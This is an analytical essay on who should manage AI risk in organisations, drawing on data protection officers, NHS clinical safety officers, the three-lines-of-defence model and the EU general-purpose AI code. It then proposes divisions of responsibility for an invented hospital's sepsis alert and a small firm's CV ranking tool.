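**A data protection officer** is compulsory under the GDPR for public bodies, and for organisations whose core activities involve monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation and monitors its compliance, but the organisation remains responsible for complying.

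The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as a conflict of interest for a data protection officer in its *X-FAB Dresden* judgment of February 2023. X-FAB, a chip maker, had dismissed its officer, who also chaired the works council. The Court held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties include deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data, because the officer would then have to review their own decisions. It left the German courts to apply this test to the facts, and the Federal Labour Court decided later that year that one person could not hold both roles.

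The ruling's test suits AI risk managers well, although the ruling doesn't apply to them. Whoever chooses the sepsis alert's threshold shouldn't also judge whether that choice was safe. The ruling does apply if an organisation adds AI risk to its data protection officer's job. The officer could keep the list of risks and comment on test results, but would probably have a conflict of interest if they also approved which applicant data the ranking tool uses.

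**Chief AI officers** in US federal agencies have a wider job. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, makes them responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks. They may waive some safeguards for high-impact AI, in writing, if following them would increase overall risk or seriously impede the agency's work, and they report these waivers to the budget office. An agency can give the title to an existing official, such as its chief information officer. The person who wants a system delivered may then also decide which safeguards to waive. A hospital should avoid giving one person both roles, although an officer with a budget and access to top management probably gets more done than an isolated compliance officer.

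### Clinical safety officers in the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) has the closest precedent for a combined-role organisation, because it has separate safety standards for manufacturers of health software (DCB0129) and organisations that use it (DCB0160). Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) describes the clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who has to approve the safety documents, as fundamental to both. Safehand, a consultancy that works with these standards, thinks requiring a clinician's approval adds "a very personal sense of jeopardy", presumably because clinicians who sign carelessly put their registration at risk. An AI risk manager who doesn't belong to a licensed profession would have less at stake personally.

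A hospital that writes its own software has to meet both standards, and one person may do the work for both. NHS Jobs' *Clinical Safety Officer* (2026) advertised a full-time post at the hospital group HCA for £65,000 to £70,000 a year. The officer would make sure that systems the group develops, buys or deploys comply with both standards.

This arrangement gives the hospital a second safety case (a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough) but not a second officer. Writing the second case makes the hospital consider its own wards as well as the product. But an officer who overlooked missing blood results in the maker's safety case will probably overlook them again in the user's. Two hospitals could solve this cheaply if each had the other's officer review one of its two safety cases.

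According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the NHS has trained and deployed thousands of clinical safety officers over the past 15 years. Health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than having to comply. Legal changes in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers.

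NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in 2025. All of them wanted clinical risk management to remain mandatory and said the standards lacked AI governance. They also considered enforcement too weak, which suggests that a hospital can appoint a safety officer who achieves little and face few consequences. A public consultation on both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to SCSC, a British network for safety engineers.

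### Three lines of defence

Many companies organise risk management in three "lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI companies. The first line provides the product or service and manages its risks. The second line helps the first manage those risks, and also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which independently checks for the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

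In the invented hospital, the data scientists and the emergency department are the first line, an AI risk manager would belong to the second, and the internal auditors are the third. The second and third lines are easy to confuse because both review other people's work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that the chief risk officer, in the second line, tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of audit, in the third, tells it how far to trust that report.

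The model does not separate building an AI system from using it, which matters to combined-role organisations. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes the first line as the department that develops and operates the AI system. A hospital could therefore set up all three lines and still have one manager in charge of both building the alert and using it. The hospital would also need a separate owner for each role within the first line.

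Schuett also collects criticisms of the model from the banking literature. Staff in the second line may be too close to the people who make the profits, or lack the skills to challenge them. They may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. A hospital can deal with the last problem fairly easily by giving its risk manager direct access to the alert's logs and to the nurses. The skills are harder to provide, since a week's training in AI is unlikely to equip a former project manager to challenge the head of data science.

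### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, divides the work in more detail. Its safety chapter is for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which pose "systemic risks" such as major accidents or loss of control. Measure 8.1 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) divides risk management into four responsibilities. The table shows the arrangements that the code presumes to be sufficient, as appropriate to the risks.

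| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it in a large company | Lighter version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or another independent body | One board member |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | No lighter version |
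| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | At least one executive |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | The board reviews the process itself from time to time |

"Oversight" here means supervision by the board, not the human oversight of a running system in Article 14. An AI risk manager would handle support and monitoring. The lighter version of that responsibility omits the ban on also running research or products. The omission is realistic, because a small company may have only three executives, but it removes the separation between the two jobs in the companies where one person is most likely to do both.

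Under the code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. One suggested sign of such an attitude is that staff say in an anonymous survey that they are comfortable raising concerns. A hospital could run such a survey among its nurses at almost no cost.

None of the three invented organisations has to follow the code, which is voluntary and meant for companies that provide the largest models. An employer that builds its ranking tool on one of those models doesn't take on the model company's commitments. Even for signatories, following the code doesn't create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The 2026 amendment also deleted the Commission's power to give a code general validity.

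On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret these commitments. It focuses on the four responsibilities, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification, and offers implementation priorities and a detailed checklist. It draws on legal analysis and best practice in other safety-critical industries. A hospital could use the checklist to find gaps in its own framework, but following it would not show that the hospital complies with Article 17.

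### The case for a dedicated post

Few people can read a model's test results, understand the AI Act and also talk to nurses about their work. A hospital with twenty AI systems could train someone in each department, but most of these people would use the knowledge only a few times a year and forget it in between. An AI risk manager who deals with every system gets regular practice, and may recognise a fault in the radiology software from an earlier problem with the sepsis alert.

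A post also provides continuity. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after putting a system into service. Few developers will stay that long, but somebody still has to know in year seven where the test results are and why the hospital accepted a threshold of 80%.

The strongest reason to appoint an AI risk manager is probably that this person is independent of the managers whose success depends on launching the system. Uber's self-driving unit had nobody with that independence before the crash in Tempe. Someone who has no launch date to meet and can go directly to the chief executive can more easily report bad news.

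Staff also seem to want clearer lines of responsibility. Ten of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed raised this need. This is a stronger argument for a good accountability framework than for a new post, since a hospital can write down who does what without hiring anybody.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is cost. A full-time officer costs more than £80,000 a year, based on the salary in the HCA advertisement plus about a quarter for pension and other employment costs. A hospital with 5,000 employees can afford that more easily than a firm with 60.

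A new post can also duplicate existing ones. A large hospital already has a data protection officer, an information security officer, a quality manager and a patient safety office. If each sends the developers a separate form about the same alert, the developers will spend their time copying answers and may stop thinking about them. The Act allows some reuse of existing systems and documents. Article 17(3) lets providers with a quality management system under another EU law add the AI requirements to it, and Article 26(9) requires deployers to use the provider's instructions for their data protection impact assessment. An AI risk manager would save work by combining the four forms into one instead of adding a fifth.

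Researchers disagree about whether AI needs its own risk staff. According to *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024), a study of AI risk management in British finance, some scholars argue that banks need such staff, while others consider banks' existing risk frameworks reasonably prepared for AI, with some changes. Even if the second view is right for banks, which have managed the risks of their models for decades, it may not hold for a hospital or an employer that has never done so.

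The most serious danger is that other managers stop feeling responsible. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya's criticism of the three lines: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Suppose the senior emergency physician hears that the alert has missed four patients this month. Before the hospital had a risk manager, she would have called the developers. Now she may assume that the risk manager already knows, while the risk manager may assume that she would have called if it mattered.

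This objection is a reason to design the post carefully, but it doesn't rule the post out. The code for general-purpose AI deals with the problem by leaving ownership of the risks with the executives who run research and products. The hospital can do the same if the risk manager never signs a decision on an owner's behalf and the list of risks names the owner of each one. The danger remains where managers see risk as paperwork for someone else to do, because a job description won't change that attitude.

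A committee is a cheaper alternative because it doesn't require a new salary. It can bring together the data protection officer, the quality manager and the developers. Three of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed mentioned AI councils or steering committees. But a committee may meet only once a month, and its members have other jobs, so somebody still has to follow up its decisions between meetings.

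### Evidence on results

Hardly any research measures whether these posts or structures reduce harm. As of 2022, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defence help organisations achieve their risk objectives. The closest evidence concerned internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but an audit may lower perceived risk simply by reassuring managers. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies linked practices of the first two lines to better financial results, which are little evidence of greater safety.

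The model is nevertheless very popular. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation used it. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works, because supervisors began recommending it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and companies may have adopted it to satisfy them. Failures in companies that used the model are also only weak evidence against it, because those companies may have used it badly.

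Other research counts documents. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* used freedom of information requests in early 2025 to find out how many technologies in the NHS had safety case reports under DCB0129, DCB0160 or both. This is a useful measure of compliance, but a product can have both reports and still injure patients. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly rates companies on whether their published frameworks include an executive risk officer, internal audit and a board committee. A company could score well on these points even if everyone ignored its risk officer.

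Schuett suggests that such evidence is scarce partly because researchers can't run randomised trials on how organisations are structured. Hospital groups may be an exception. A group with 20 hospitals could appoint AI risk managers in ten chosen at random, and in the other ten two years later. Researchers could then compare how many days the hospitals took to repair faults after they were first reported. A trial with 20 hospitals would detect only a large effect, but it would still provide better evidence than we have now.

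### Tasks in a large hospital

Suppose the invented hospital runs its own sepsis alert and twenty AI products from vendors. If the alert needs 40 days of risk work a year and each vendor product needs five, the total is 140 days. A full-time employee works about 220 days a year, which leaves 80 for incidents, staff training and new systems. On these illustrative figures, the hospital has enough work for a full-time AI risk manager. If it had only the alert, the work would take less than one day a week, and the hospital should add it to an existing job in the patient safety office.

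The risk manager should work in the patient safety office, report to the chief executive and have the right to speak to the board privately. They can then also read the alert's logs for the office.

| Who | Main tasks | May they stop the alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Supervises the arrangement and receives the risk manager's report twice a year | Yes, through the chief executive |
| Chief executive | Settles disputes between the owners | Yes |
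| Head of data science | Builds, documents and repairs the alert | Yes, and must act if it breaches the Act |
| Senior emergency physician | Accepts or refuses each version, and chooses and trains the overseers | Yes, and must suspend it if it presents a risk |
| Senior nurse on shift | Oversees the alert and reports suspected faults | Yes, immediately and without asking anyone |
| AI risk manager | Keeps the list of risks, organises the tests with seeded errors and follows up repairs | Yes, after telling the nurse in charge |
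| Internal auditors | Check once a year whether the others did these tasks | No, but they can go straight to the board |

The risk manager warns the nurse in charge before stopping the alert so that nobody on the ward relies on a score that is no longer updating.

The two owners, the head of data science and the physician, still decide together on a restart. The risk manager has no vote, because voting would make them partly responsible for a decision they later have to review. The risk manager can object in writing, in which case the chief executive decides and records the reason.

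The hospital should also write some of the safeguards that data protection officers have into the risk manager's contract. Nobody may instruct the risk manager on what to conclude, and their pay must not depend on launches. The chief executive should need the board's approval to dismiss them.

### Tasks in a firm with 60 employees

A 60-person firm that built its own CV ranking tool should first ask whether the tool is worth the trouble. Suppose the firm receives 3,000 applications a year and reading each one takes four minutes, or 200 hours in total. If the recruiter still checks half of them, the tool saves 100 hours. Even one eight-hour day of risk work a month would take up 96 of those hours, before counting development, documentation or testing. The firm might still want the tool because it shortlists faster or finds better candidates, but it would need evidence of that.

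If the firm goes ahead, a full-time risk manager makes no sense. It can pay an outside adviser for one day a month and divide the other tasks among its existing staff.

| Who | Main tasks | May they stop the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing director | Takes overall responsibility and decides on a restart | Yes |
| Lead developer | Builds, documents and repairs the tool | Yes |
| HR manager | Accepts or refuses each version and makes sure the recruiter has enough time | Yes |
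| Recruiter | Oversees the rankings and reports suspected faults | Yes, immediately and without asking anyone |
| Finance manager | Receives complaints from applicants and staff, and passes them to the adviser | No |
| Outside adviser | Keeps the list of risks, tests the tool with altered CVs and runs the tests with seeded errors | Yes, until the managing director replies in writing |

The finance manager has no expertise in AI but also has no stake in the tool, and can record the date of a complaint and forward it to the adviser. The adviser then judges whether the firm has to report it to the authorities.

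The managing director is the weak point, having probably approved the money for the tool and also deciding whether to restart it. The firm is too small to avoid this, but it can at least require the adviser to state in writing whether the fault is gone, and the director to record the reasons for any restart against that advice. The adviser also depends on the director for the fee, so a six-month notice period would make it harder to drop the adviser soon after a critical report.
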